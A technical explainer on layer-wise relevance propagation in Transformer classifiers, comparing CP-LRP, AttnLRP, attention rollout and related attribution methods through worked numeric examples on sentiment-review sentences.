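# Layer-wise relevance propagation in Transformers and how irrelevant attention distorts its token explanations

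## What layer-wise relevance propagation computes

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It takes the score the network computed for one class and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until every part of the input has a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), where the shares belong to pixels and together form a heatmap. In 2017 *What is relevant in a text document?* applied it to text. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applied it to BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. These language models are Transformers, networks in which components called attention heads carry information from one piece of a text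 to another.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) tries to compute what a network used to reach its prediction. Take the film review sentence "it's a charming and often affecting journey", which is labeled "positive" in SST-2, a standard collection of review sentences with positive or negative labels. Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) used it in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* to compare explanation methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Most readers would attribute the label to "charming" and many to "affecting", although Song and colleagues count "affecting" among the less crucial words. Intuitions about the sentence can therefore differ, and they only show what a person would have used.

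### The parts of the classifier

BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It also adds a [CLS] token at the front and a [SEP] token at the end to mark where a piece of text stops. The review becomes eleven tokens, counting the apostrophe and the "s" separately. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers, and the standard small version of BERT updates these vectors in twelve successive blocks. After the last block, a small classifier turns the [CLS] vector into one raw score per class, called a logit. LRP distributes the logit for "positive".

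Each block has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part several heads work side by side, twelve per block in this version of BERT. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output for that token is the weighted sum of the values. In the notation that Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, use for the standard design,

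$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The block joins the outputs of its heads end to end and multiplies them by one more matrix. To say that a head "attends to" a token means only that the token's weight is large.

The feed-forward part is a small two-layer network that processes each token's vector separately. Both parts have a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output, so a token's vector passes through even where the part contributes little. LayerNorm then subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation.

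Of these components, only the attention heads move information between tokens. The classifier takes only the [CLS] vector as input, so "charming" can influence the label only through a head, and any relevance assigned to "charming" must also have passed back through a head. Relevance at [CLS] can also pass back through the residual connections, but it then stays at [CLS].

### Relevance and conservation

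The relevance of a neuron, head or token is the share of the model's output score that LRP assigns to it. A positive value counts as evidence for the class and a negative value as evidence against it. The central requirement is conservation, by which the total stays the same from one layer to the next:

$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_{j}R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_{i}R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_{t}R_t^{(0)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the logit, $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and the last sum runs over the input tokens (a token's relevance is the sum over the entries of its vector). Many explanation methods are designed to produce scores that add up to the output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) points out that LRP also requires each layer, component or even neuron to pass on all the relevance it receives.

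Conservation alone does not make an explanation meaningful. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints and warned that many solutions satisfy them, including meaningless ones. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) describes two heatmaps that conserve the score perfectly, one that spreads it evenly over all pixels and one that puts all of it on the first pixel. In the review, an explanation that placed the entire logit on [CLS] would also conserve the score. *HiLRP* (2026), a recent extension of the method to image Transformers, treats conservation as what separates a relevance map from a saliency heuristic. That claim holds for the total relevance, but where the relevance goes depends on the propagation rule.

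### The ε-rule

Most of a Transformer's parameters sit in linear layers, in which a neuron $j$ computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias:

$$z_j=\sum_i x_i w_{ij}+b_j .$$

The ε-rule splits the neuron's relevance in proportion to each input's signed contribution $x_i w_{ij}$:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

Take one neuron with two inputs and no bias. The first input has the value 2 and the weight 3, so it contributes +6. The second has the value 1 and the weight −2 and contributes −2. The neuron's output is 4. If this neuron is the output of the model, its relevance is also 4, and with a negligible ε the rule gives

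- first input: (6 / 4) × 4 = 6
- second input: (−2 / 4) × 4 = −2

The shares sum to 4, as conservation requires. Each share also matches its input's leave-one-out score, the change in the output when that input is removed. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 4 to −2, a drop of 6, and setting the second to zero raises it from 4 to 6. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that LRP and leave-one-out always agree in a purely linear network. This agreement is a good reason to trust the rule in linear layers, but it does not automatically extend to the parts of a Transformer that multiply inputs together or normalise them.

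The first input received more relevance than there was to distribute, because the second received a negative amount. This effect grows when contributions nearly cancel. If the second input had contributed −5.9, the output would be 0.1, and one unit of relevance at the neuron would split into +60 and −59. The stabiliser ε is meant for such cases. Setting ε = 0.1 shrinks the shares to +30 and −29.5, but they then sum to 0.5 because the stabiliser absorbs half of the relevance. Bach and colleagues accepted this loss to keep the scores bounded.

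Non-linear activation functions, which follow many linear layers, need no splitting. Arras and colleagues pass the relevance through them unchanged.

### The positive-only rule

Bach and colleagues also proposed a rule that does not need to divide by a nearly cancelled sum. It normalises the positive and the negative contributions separately and weights the two groups with factors α and β, where α + β = 1. (Other authors, among them those of *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), flip the sign of β and write α − β = 1.) With α = 2 and β = −1 the neuron above gives its inputs +8 and −4. With α = 1 and β = 0 the negative group drops out, and what remains is the positive-only rule:

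$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^{+}}{\sum_{k}(x_k w_{kj})^{+}}\,R_j ,$$

where the superscript + means that negative values count as zero. On the same neuron the first input receives (6 / 6) × 4 = 4 and the second receives nothing. The total is still 4. But the second input did lower the output by 2, and no trace of that remains in the explanation.

Deep Taylor Decomposition, a framework from Montavon and colleagues, provides the theoretical case for this rule. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the neuron's inputs and approximates that function to first order around a root point, an input at which the relevance would be zero. For neurons with non-negative inputs and no positive bias, searching for the root by shrinking only the inputs that have positive weights gives the positive-only rule. Its scores are never negative and they conserve the total relevance. Montavon and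 colleagues state that this approach assumes the model is free of contradictory evidence. That may be reasonable for a detector that reports how much of an object is in a picture, but a review that calls a film "charming but overlong" does contain contradictory evidence.

The positive-only rule discards more information in a deep network than on a single neuron. Suppose a review says "not boring", where "boring" activates a neuron that lowers the positive logit and "not" reduces that activation without bringing it to zero. The ε-rule gives the neuron negative relevance, and "not" contributes negatively to the neuron, so the two signs multiply to give "not" a positive score. The positive-only rule gives the neuron no relevance, so neither word receives any through it.

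The derivation also requires non-negative inputs, but activations in BERT take both signs. Song and colleagues write that LRP assumes non-negative activation functions, so they keep only the non-negative products $x_i w_{ij}$. That assumption belongs to the positive-only rule and its derivation. LRP itself does not require discarding the negative products, since the 2015 formulation by Bach and colleagues explicitly covered the hyperbolic tangent, which can output negative values. Song and colleagues also start the backward pass from 1 for the target class instead of from its logit. This changes the scale of the relevance but, when the logit is positive, not the relative shares.

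### What the biases absorb

The example so far had no bias. Give the neuron a bias of +1 and its output becomes 5. The ε-rule, with the bias included in the denominator, still assigns 6 and −2 to the inputs, which sum to 4, and the missing unit stays with the bias. A bias of −1 has the reverse effect: the output is 3, the inputs still hold 4 between them, and one unit has appeared from nowhere. Bach and colleagues state the general relation, with ε set to zero, as

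$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j}=R_j\left(1-\frac{b_j}{z_j}\right),$$

where $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the amount that neuron $j$ sends to input $i$.

A trained BERT-style Transformer has biases in nearly every linear layer, so the token scores may not add up exactly to the logit. Arras and colleagues say the sum is exact only if every bias in the model is zero, and they suggest setting the biases to zero to check whether an implementation is correct. A gap between the sum and the logit therefore does not prove that relevance went to the wrong tokens.

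Some implementations close the gap by leaving the bias out of the denominator. You et al. write the ε-rule this way, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) justifies the omission by arguing that a bias carries no information about the particular input. In the example with a bias of +1, the inputs then receive 7.5 and −2.5, which again sum to 5. This restores conservation by assigning the bias's share of the relevance to the inputs. Anyone comparing scores from two software packages should know which version each one uses.

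### How LRP differs from gradients and attention weights

A gradient measures local sensitivity, or how fast the output would change if an input changed by a tiny amount. The example neuron's gradients are its weights, 3 and −2, whatever the inputs are. If the first input were 0, its gradient would still be 3, but its relevance would be 0 because it contributed nothing. Bach and colleagues make the more general objection that an explanation should account for a function's value at a point, and the slope there has no direct relationship to that value.

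Montavon and colleagues saw the difference in an experiment on handwritten digits. They trained a small network to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Squared gradients placed considerable relevance on the border of the image, which contains no information, while Deep Taylor Decomposition's scores covered the digit more completely.

In the example, multiplying each gradient by its input gives 3 × 2 = 6 and −2 × 1 = −2, exactly the scores of the ε-rule. The two methods differ in the attention heads and in LayerNorm. Ali and colleagues showed that gradient times input breaks conservation there, and LRP needs special rules for these components. Arras and colleagues point out that a drawback of this family of methods is treating parts of the model as linear, a simplification that plain gradients avoid.

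Raw attention weights show only how much of each token's value vector a head mixed into its output, not how large that value was. A weight of 0.9 on [SEP] contributes 0.09 if the value there is 0.1, while a weight of 0.1 on "charming" contributes 0.5 if the value there is 5. You et al. add that attention weights also leave out the feed-forward blocks and the residual connections. The weights are also the same whether one wants to explain the evidence for "positive" or for "negative", whereas LRP starts from the logit of a chosen class and gives a separate explanation for each.

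### Where the relevance has to go

LRP cannot ignore attention, however, because relevance that starts at [CLS] reaches the words of the review only through the attention heads. Some heads put most of their weight on [SEP], punctuation or words like "a", which seem to have nothing to do with whether a review is positive. A conserving rule has to pass on all the relevance that reaches such a head. Song and colleagues argue that these heads disturb the backward flow of relevance and confuse the explanation. The harm they can do depends on how much relevance reaches them, which may be little, since LRP ranked a small number of heads in each layer far above the rest in the translation models that Voita and colleagues studied. The network may also really use [SEP] or "a" to compute its score, in which case a high value there would be correct, even if it looks odd.

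## How relevance passes through an attention layer

For one token in a BERT block, let $x$ be the vector that enters the block and $u$ the vector that the attention part computes for it. With the residual connection and LayerNorm, the output is

$$y=\text{LayerNorm}(x+u),\qquad u=\sum_{h=1}^{12} o^{h}W^{h}+b,$$

where $o^h$ is the output of head $h$, $W^h$ is that head's slice of the output matrix, and $b$ is a bias. LRP goes through these operations in reverse. It starts at LayerNorm, splits the relevance at the addition, divides the attention part's share among the heads, and then has to get from each head's output back to the tokens. GPT-2 and LLaMA normalise before the heads instead of after the addition, which changes the order of the steps but not the rules.

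The ε-rule covers every linear step. LayerNorm, the product of attention weights and values, and the softmax need their own rules. The formulas below omit the stabiliser ε for readability.

### LayerNorm

For each entry $s_i$ of the vector $s=x+u$, LayerNorm computes

$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\frac{s_i-\mathbb{E}[s]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}[s]+c}}+\beta_i ,$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\beta_i$ are learned and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take a vector with only two entries, (3, 1), and ignore $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so the output is (1, −1). Doubling the vector to (6, 2) gives (1, −1) again, because LayerNorm removes the scale of its input.

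Gradient times input fails here for that reason. If scaling all the entries together has no effect on the output, their gradient-times-input scores have to sum to almost zero, however much relevance arrived from above. Ali and colleagues derived the exact relation:

$$\sum_i R(s_i)=\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}[s]}{\text{Var}[s]+c}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and $c=10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the relevance remains after LayerNorm. In BERT, the residual connection also passes through LayerNorm, so relevance is lost on every path.

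Their remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a constant while computing the explanation. LayerNorm then only subtracts a mean and multiplies by a fixed number, both of which are linear, and the ε-rule applies:

$$R(s_i)=\sum_j \frac{s_i\,(\delta_{ij}-\tfrac{1}{N})}{\sum_{k}s_{k}\,(\delta_{kj}-\tfrac{1}{N})}\,R(y_j).$$

Here $N$ is the number of entries in the vector, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the first output in the example holds one unit of relevance. The input 3 contributed 3 × ½ = 1.5 to that output and the input 1 contributed 1 × (−½) = −0.5, so they receive 1.5 and −0.5 units of relevance, which sum to one.

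*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) treats LayerNorm the same way as CP-LRP, deriving this treatment from Deep Taylor Decomposition with the reference point at zero. Relevance then passes unchanged through the division by the standard deviation, and the ε-rule handles the subtraction of the mean.

Ali and colleagues compared the logit with the sum of the input scores for two Transformers, one trained on SST-2 and one on images of handwritten digits. With their LayerNorm and attention rules, the two numbers nearly matched, and the researchers suspect that biases caused the small gaps that remained. With plain gradient times input, the sums for the digit model were almost anticorrelated with the logit. Ali and colleagues also rebuilt SST-2 reviews from blank tokens, restoring the most relevant tokens first, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class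 recovered. The LayerNorm rule alone raised the score for this recovery from 0.847 to 0.907, the attention rule alone raised it to 0.855, and both together raised it to 0.908.

### The residual connection and the division among heads

At the addition $s=x+u$, both inputs have a weight of one. The ε-rule splits the relevance of each entry in proportion to the two summands:

$$R(x_i)=\frac{x_i}{x_i+u_i}\,R(s_i),\qquad R(u_i)=\frac{u_i}{x_i+u_i}\,R(s_i).$$

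If the original vector contributes 3 to an entry and the attention part contributes 1, a relevance of 4 at that entry splits into 3 units for the residual connection and 1 for the heads. The 3 units stay with the same token, so when the attention part barely changes the vector, little relevance can usually move to other tokens. However, if $x_i$ and $u_i$ nearly cancel in an entry, both shares become inflated.

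The output matrix is an ordinary linear layer. Entry $p$ of head $h$ receives

$$R(o^h_p)=\sum_k \frac{o^h_p\,W^h_{pk}}{u_k}\,R(u_k),$$

and the relevance of the head is the sum over its entries. In the standard small BERT a token's vector has 768 entries, and each of the twelve heads supplies 64 of the numbers that the output matrix combines. The bias $b$ is part of $u_k$ and absorbs its share as in any linear layer.

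This formula does not include the tokens that a head attended to. Two heads with the same output and the same slice of the output matrix receive the same relevance, even if one attends to "charming" and the other to [SEP]. The attention weights are used only in the next step, which distributes each head's relevance among particular tokens.

For image Transformers, Achtibat and colleagues replace the ε-rule in the linear layers, because it produced noisy heatmaps there. Their substitute, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's output. For a neuron with a positive output the formula is

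$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}+\gamma z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j+\gamma\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}\,R_j ,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$. With γ = 0 this is the ε-rule, and as γ grows without limit it becomes the positive-only rule. For contributions of +6 and −2 and a relevance of 4, γ = 1 gives 4.8 and −0.8. They saw no such noise in language models and kept the ε-rule for them.

### Why the product of weights and values is the hard step

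Inside a head, let $A_{ji}$ be the weight with which token $j$ attends to token $i$, and let $V_{ip}$ be entry $p$ of token $i$'s value vector. The head's output for token $j$ is

$$O_{jp}=\sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}.$$

An attention head multiplies its attention weights $A$, which the model computes from the queries and keys, by the values $V$, so both factors of each product depend on the text. In a linear layer, one factor is a trained weight that is the same for every text, and the factor that depends on the text receives all the relevance.

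When an attention weight of 0.75 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 3, and setting either factor to zero removes all of it. Crediting each factor with its full effect would therefore assign 6 units of relevance where there are only 3. Achtibat and colleagues prove that applying the ε-rule to both factors breaks conservation in this way, and they say that an LRP variant Ding and colleagues proposed for translation models in 2017 makes this error.

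The following example shows what the different rules do. In the review "charming but overlong", suppose that one head lets [CLS] attend to "charming" and "overlong" and to nothing else. The comparison of query and keys gives the attention logits (the scores before the softmax) ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for "charming" and 0 for "overlong". Since $e^{\ln 3}=3$ and $e^0=1$, the softmax turns them into the weights 0.75 and 0.25. Each value vector has a single entry, which is 4 for "charming" and −4 for "overlong". The output is

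$$0.75\times 4+0.25\times(-4)=2,$$

and its relevance is also 2.

Plain gradient times input assigns 3 and −1 to the values, which already add up to the full 2. It then assigns about 1.65 to the query and another 1.65 to the keys, which raises the total to about 5.3. Ali and colleagues traced this surplus to the covariance between the attention logits and the vectors that the head averages, with the attention weights as probabilities. The surplus is zero only if this covariance is zero, which is unlikely because the model computes both the logits and the vectors from the same tokens.

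### CP-LRP sends everything through the values

CP-LRP removes the problem by treating $A$ as a constant. The head then really is a linear layer with weights $A_{ji}$, and the ε-rule gives

$$R(V_{ip})=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}),\qquad R(A_{ji})=0.$$

In the example, "charming" receives (3 / 2) × 2 = 3 and "overlong" receives (−1 / 2) × 2 = −1. These sum to 2, so the rule conserves relevance. The softmax, the queries and the keys receive no relevance, and the backward pass needs no rules for them.

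Arras and colleagues point out that this is an older rule for recurrent networks under a new name. In those networks, a number called a gate multiplies a signal to control how much of it passes. The older rule, "signal-take-all", assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. In an attention head, the attention weight is the gate and the value is the signal.

### AttnLRP splits the relevance and continues through the softmax

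AttnLRP gives each factor half of the relevance of the product:

$$R(A_{ji})=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}),\qquad R(V_{ip})=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}).$$

Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors can be switched on. Both factors start at zero, so the product stays at zero until the second one is switched on. Each factor is second in half of the orders, so each receives half of the product. In the example, the values receive 1.5 and −0.5, and so do the two attention weights.

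The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax. For the logit $z_{ji}$ that produced the weight $A_{ji}$, the rule is

$$R(z_{ji})=z_{ji}\Big(R(A_{ji})-A_{ji}\sum_{k}R(A_{jk})\Big).$$

The subtraction reflects the fact that raising one logit in a softmax raises its own weight and lowers all the others. A logit is therefore credited only if its weight has more than a proportionate share of the relevance. Arras and colleagues prove that the rule is the same as gradient times input for this one layer.

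The weights in the example hold 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 unit in total. The logits receive

- "charming": 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 1) ≈ 0.82
- "overlong": 0 × (−0.5 − 0.25 × 1) = 0

The logits are themselves products of queries and keys, $z_{ji}=\sum_r Q_{jr}K_{ir}/\sqrt{d_k}$, and again both factors depend on the text. AttnLRP halves the relevance once more. As You and colleagues write out the rule,

$$R(Q_{jr})=\sum_i\frac{Q_{jr}K_{ir}/\sqrt{d_k}}{2\,z_{ji}}\,R(z_{ji}),\qquad R(K_{ir})=\sum_j\frac{Q_{jr}K_{ir}/\sqrt{d_k}}{2\,z_{ji}}\,R(z_{ji}).$$

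Half of the 0.82 goes to the query, which belongs to [CLS], and half to the key of "charming".

| Relevance in the example | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| "charming", through its value | 3 | 1.5 |
| "charming", through its key | 0 | 0.41 |
| "overlong", through its value | −1 | −0.5 |
| "overlong", through its key | 0 | 0 |
| [CLS], through its query | 0 | 0.41 |
| missing after the softmax | 0 | 0.18 |
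| Total | 2 | 2 |

The matrices that turn a token's vector into a query, a key and a value are linear layers, so the ε-rule propagates relevance from all three back to the vectors that entered the block. The relevance passed to the block below for each token is the sum of what arrives through its value, through its key and query if the variant uses them, and through the residual connection.

### Whether the softmax rule conserves relevance

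Arras et al. state that the softmax rule does not conserve relevance, but You et al. write that the AttnLRP rules, including the softmax rule, "conserve relevance locally". The example supports Arras et al., since the softmax receives 1 and passes on 0.82, which accounts for the missing 0.18. Both product rules pass on everything they receive, as 2 becomes 1 + 1 and 0.82 becomes 0.41 + 0.41.

The softmax conserves relevance only if the relevance absorbed by its default output is counted as preserved. Achtibat and colleagues note that a softmax over $N$ tokens gives each token a weight of $1/N$ even when all the logits are zero. They compare this default to a bias and follow the convention of Bach and colleagues for linear layers, which counts the relevance a bias absorbs as preserved.

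In the example, however, the gap of 0.18 comes entirely from replacing a curved function with a straight line. The default contributes nothing to it, because with both logits at zero, both weights would be ½, the values 4 and −4 would cancel, and the head would output 0. Achtibat and colleagues say that their bias term contains this approximation error.

The softmax can also err by adding relevance instead of absorbing it. If the value of "overlong" is −8 instead of −4, the head outputs 1. With a relevance of 1 at the output, the attention weights receive 0.5 in total, and the logits receive 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ 1.24 and 0. The softmax has added 0.74 units, so "absorption" is not a good general description of the rule.

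For a single attending token, the total that reaches its logits is

$$\sum_i R(z_i)=\sum_i z_i\,R(A_i)-\bar z\sum_i R(A_i),\qquad \bar z=\sum_i A_i z_i .$$

If a head spreads its attention evenly, all its logits are equal and the right-hand side is zero. The half of the relevance that AttnLRP assigned to the attention weights then disappears from the total, and the tokens share only the half that went through the values. CP-LRP passes all the relevance through the values, so heads with flat attention contribute half as much to the summed token scores under AttnLRP as they do under CP-LRP.

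A practical reason to accept this loss is that forcing conservation can lead to division by zero. If each weight's relevance passed to its logit unchanged, "overlong" in the example would have a relevance of −0.5 at a logit of exactly 0, and the query-key rule would have to divide −0.5 by zero. Sharing the missing 0.18 equally between the two logits would put 0.09 on the same zero logit and cause the same problem. A stabiliser only replaces the zero divisor with a very small number.

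Achtibat and colleagues show this problem in a real language model by explaining one predicted digit in an answer about the height that climbers reached on Mount Everest in 1922. Both ways of forcing conservation produced positive and negative scores as large as $10^{15}$ in magnitude, and the heatmaps looked like random noise. The scores of AttnLRP and CP-LRP lay between −4 and 4. The softmax rule avoids the problem because it multiplies by the logit, so a logit of zero always receives zero relevance.

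### Computing the scores with a modified gradient

A direct implementation of LRP replaces the backward function of every layer with the matching rule. There is a simpler way, which builds on the match between gradient times input and the ε-rule in linear layers. Let $f$ be the logit being explained and define relevance as $R_i=x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. The chain rule gives

$$R_i=x_i\sum_j w_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j ,$$

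since $\partial f/\partial z_j=R_j/z_j$ by the same definition. Arras and colleagues add that a program computing the left-hand form never divides by $z_j$, so it does not need a stabiliser.

Only the non-linear components need changes, and these changes don't affect the model's output. Deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch can detach a quantity, using its value in the forward pass but treating it as a constant when computing gradients. Detaching the right quantities makes ordinary gradient times input return LRP scores. In the table, square brackets mark a detached quantity.

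| Component | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | divide by [standard deviation] | same |
| Weights times values | $[A]\,V$ | $\tfrac12AV+[\tfrac12AV]$ |
| Softmax | receives no relevance | unchanged |
| Queries times keys | receives no relevance | $\tfrac12QK^{\top}+[\tfrac12QK^{\top}]$ |
| Activation function $g$ | $x\,[g(x)/x]$ | same |

Ali and colleagues introduced the trick for the attention weights and LayerNorm. Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP and proved that it reproduces the explicit rule for each component. For example, the two halves in the AttnLRP column add up to the original product, but the gradient flows through only one of them, so each factor receives half of the relevance.

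The last row of the table may cause confusion because CP-LRP scores from the original 2022 code can differ from those of later implementations, even though the attention rule is identical. Arras and colleagues report that the original code left out the rule for activation functions, so it passed relevance through the feed-forward part by the ordinary gradient.

Each explanation takes one forward pass and about one backward pass. Ali and colleagues say that their version runs at least as fast as gradient times input, and usually faster, because detaching the attention weights leaves fewer gradients to compute. For AttnLRP, Arras and colleagues timed the detaching implementation against Achtibat and colleagues' toolbox, which computes every rule explicitly. Across 1,000 sentences and two types of GPU, the median speed-up from detaching was 1.83 to 1.98 times on the small BERT and 1.54 to 1.61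 times on Llama-3.2-1B. These figures compare two implementations of the same method, so they do not show how much slower AttnLRP is than an ordinary backward pass.

Leave-one-out needs a new forward pass for every token it removes, which is practical for the nine words and punctuation marks of "it's a charming and often affecting journey" but not for a document of several thousand tokens. The backward pass uses more memory, however, because the program has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass. Achtibat and colleagues recommend storing only some of these results and recomputing the rest. This requires a second forward pass, but memory use then grows only with the square root of the number of layers.

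### What each variant can and cannot show

CP-LRP assigns a token no relevance for its effect on the attention weights. In the example with the values 4 and −4, equal weights would have produced an output of 0. The head outputs 2 only because the query of [CLS] matched the key of "charming" better than the key of "overlong", but CP-LRP assigns 3 and −1 to the two values and nothing to the query. A token that affects the weights can still receive relevance, but only through its value or its residual connection.

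This limitation can also hide a token's negative effect on the output. Suppose [CLS] puts a weight of 0.75 on [SEP], whose value is 0, and 0.25 on "charming", whose value is 4. The head outputs 1. If the head could not attend to [SEP], all the weight would go to "charming" and the output would be 4, so attending to [SEP] lowers the output by 3. CP-LRP nevertheless assigns 1 to "charming" and 0 to [SEP].

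AttnLRP can capture the effect. Suppose the logits are ln 3 for [SEP] and 0 for "charming". The attention weight on "charming" has 0.5 units of relevance and the weight on [SEP] has none, so the logit of [SEP] receives 1.10 × (0 − 0.75 × 0.5) ≈ −0.41. Half of that goes to the query of [CLS] and half to the key of [SEP], which gives [SEP] a score of −0.21. This score has the right sign but is far smaller in magnitude than the 3-unit reduction that [SEP] actually causes.

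Even the sign is less reliable than it looks. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 0 for [SEP] and −ln 3 for "charming" produce the same weights and the same output. With those logits, AttnLRP assigns the −0.41 to the logit of "charming" and nothing to that of [SEP]. The total is unchanged, so AttnLRP does show that the steering counted against the head's output. But which token's key receives the negative relevance depends on a constant added to both logits, which has no effect on what the head computes.

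AttnLRP also assigns a relevance to each neuron in the queries and keys, which CP-LRP leaves at zero. Achtibat et al. regard this as a main advantage, and in their tests AttnLRP was more faithful than CP-LRP. You et al. found that CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out, and they object that the equal split depends on the order in which a program multiplies its factors.

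## Token scores built from attention maps, gradients and relevance

CP-LRP and AttnLRP propagate relevance back through every layer to the input vectors. A second family of methods uses only the attention maps, which are the tables of attention weights inside the heads. These methods score each head's map, merge the maps in a block into one table with a row and a column for every token, and usually multiply the tables of all the blocks. The [CLS] row of the result holds the token scores. Mask-LRP, the head-masking method of Song and colleagues, builds on this family.

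In the formulas below, $A^{(l,h)}$ is the attention map of head $h$ in block $l$. A model has $L$ blocks, numbered from the input, and $H$ heads per block.

### Raw attention in the last block

The simplest score for token $i$ is the average weight that [CLS] gives it in the last block:

$$s_i=\frac1H\sum_h A^{(L,h)}_{\text{CLS},i}.$$

By the last block, however, the vector at the position of "charming" also contains information from other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters. They trained a Transformer with six blocks to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model needs "key" to predict a singular verb. They replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word marker and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. This method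 is similar to leave-one-out.

Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and the attention of [CLS] was 0.69 in the first block, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. In the plotted examples, the weights above the third block were almost uniform.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed as a remedy, traces attention back to the input. They approximate a block as adding a weighted average of the token vectors to the vectors themselves, $V_{l+1}=(\bar A^{(l)}+I)V_l$, where $\bar A^{(l)}$ is the average map of the heads and the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. Rescaling the rows to sum to one and multiplying the blocks gives

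$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\bar A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \text{rollout}=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}.$$

Suppose a model has two blocks. In the upper block, [CLS] attends only to "journey". In the lower block, "journey" attends only to "charming", and [CLS] attends to itself. Raw attention gives "journey" a score of 1 and "charming" 0. Rollout gives 0.5 to [CLS], 0.25 to "journey" and 0.25 to "charming", because it also includes the lower block's attention from "journey" to "charming".

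Some versions of rollout, including *GMAR* (2025), which adds gradients for image Transformers, use $\bar A+I$ without the factor of one half. Over $L$ layers, this multiplies every score by $2^L$ and does not change the ranking.

On the verb task, rollout raised the correlation in the last block from 0.29 to 0.71. The gain was much smaller on SST-2, where Abnar and Zuidema used a compact version of BERT and compared the scores with input gradients for 100 reviews. The correlation there was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

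Rollout always assigns half of the result to the residual connection, whereas LRP calculates that share for each text. Rollout also gives all heads equal weight and, like raw attention, ignores the values and the chosen class.

Researchers still use rollout, with these limits in mind. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) keeps it as a close readout of how a Transformer routes information, but acknowledges that it does not distinguish between classes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for the rollout approximation, not for the exact evolution of the model's internal vectors.

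### Partial LRP

Partial LRP uses relevance to decide how much each head counts. Voita and colleagues ran LRP backwards from the translation model's highest logit and scored each head by the relevance of its output, which in the notation of the last section is

$$R_h=\sum_{j,p}R(O^h_{jp}).$$

They wanted to rank heads, so they stopped there and computed no token scores. Later researchers turned the idea into an explanation method by reading off the relevance of the last block's attention weights:

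$$s_i=\frac1H\sum_h R\big(A^{(L,h)}_{\text{CLS},i}\big).$$

A head that contributes little to the output now adds little to the score, even if it attends strongly to [SEP]. The method needs an LRP variant that assigns relevance to attention weights, which CP-LRP does not do. The method also shares a weakness with raw attention, because it uses only the last block and treats each position there as if it still contained only its original word.

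### Relevance times the class gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined relevance with rollout. In their follow-up work they call the method Transformer attribution. For a chosen class with output $y$, it computes

$$\bar A^{(l)}=I+\frac1H\sum_h\left(\nabla A^{(l,h)}\odot R(A^{(l,h)})\right)^+,\qquad C=\bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}.$$

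Here $\nabla A$ is the gradient $\partial y/\partial A$, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the superscript + sets negative products to zero. The relevance comes from a backward pass that starts at 1 for the chosen class, uses the positive-only rule in linear layers and rescales the result at attention products and residual connections.

The explanation is the [CLS] row of $C$ without the entries for special tokens. Dropping these entries removes any score on [SEP] from the final heatmap, which can make an explanation look cleaner without changing how the method treats the heads that attend to [SEP].

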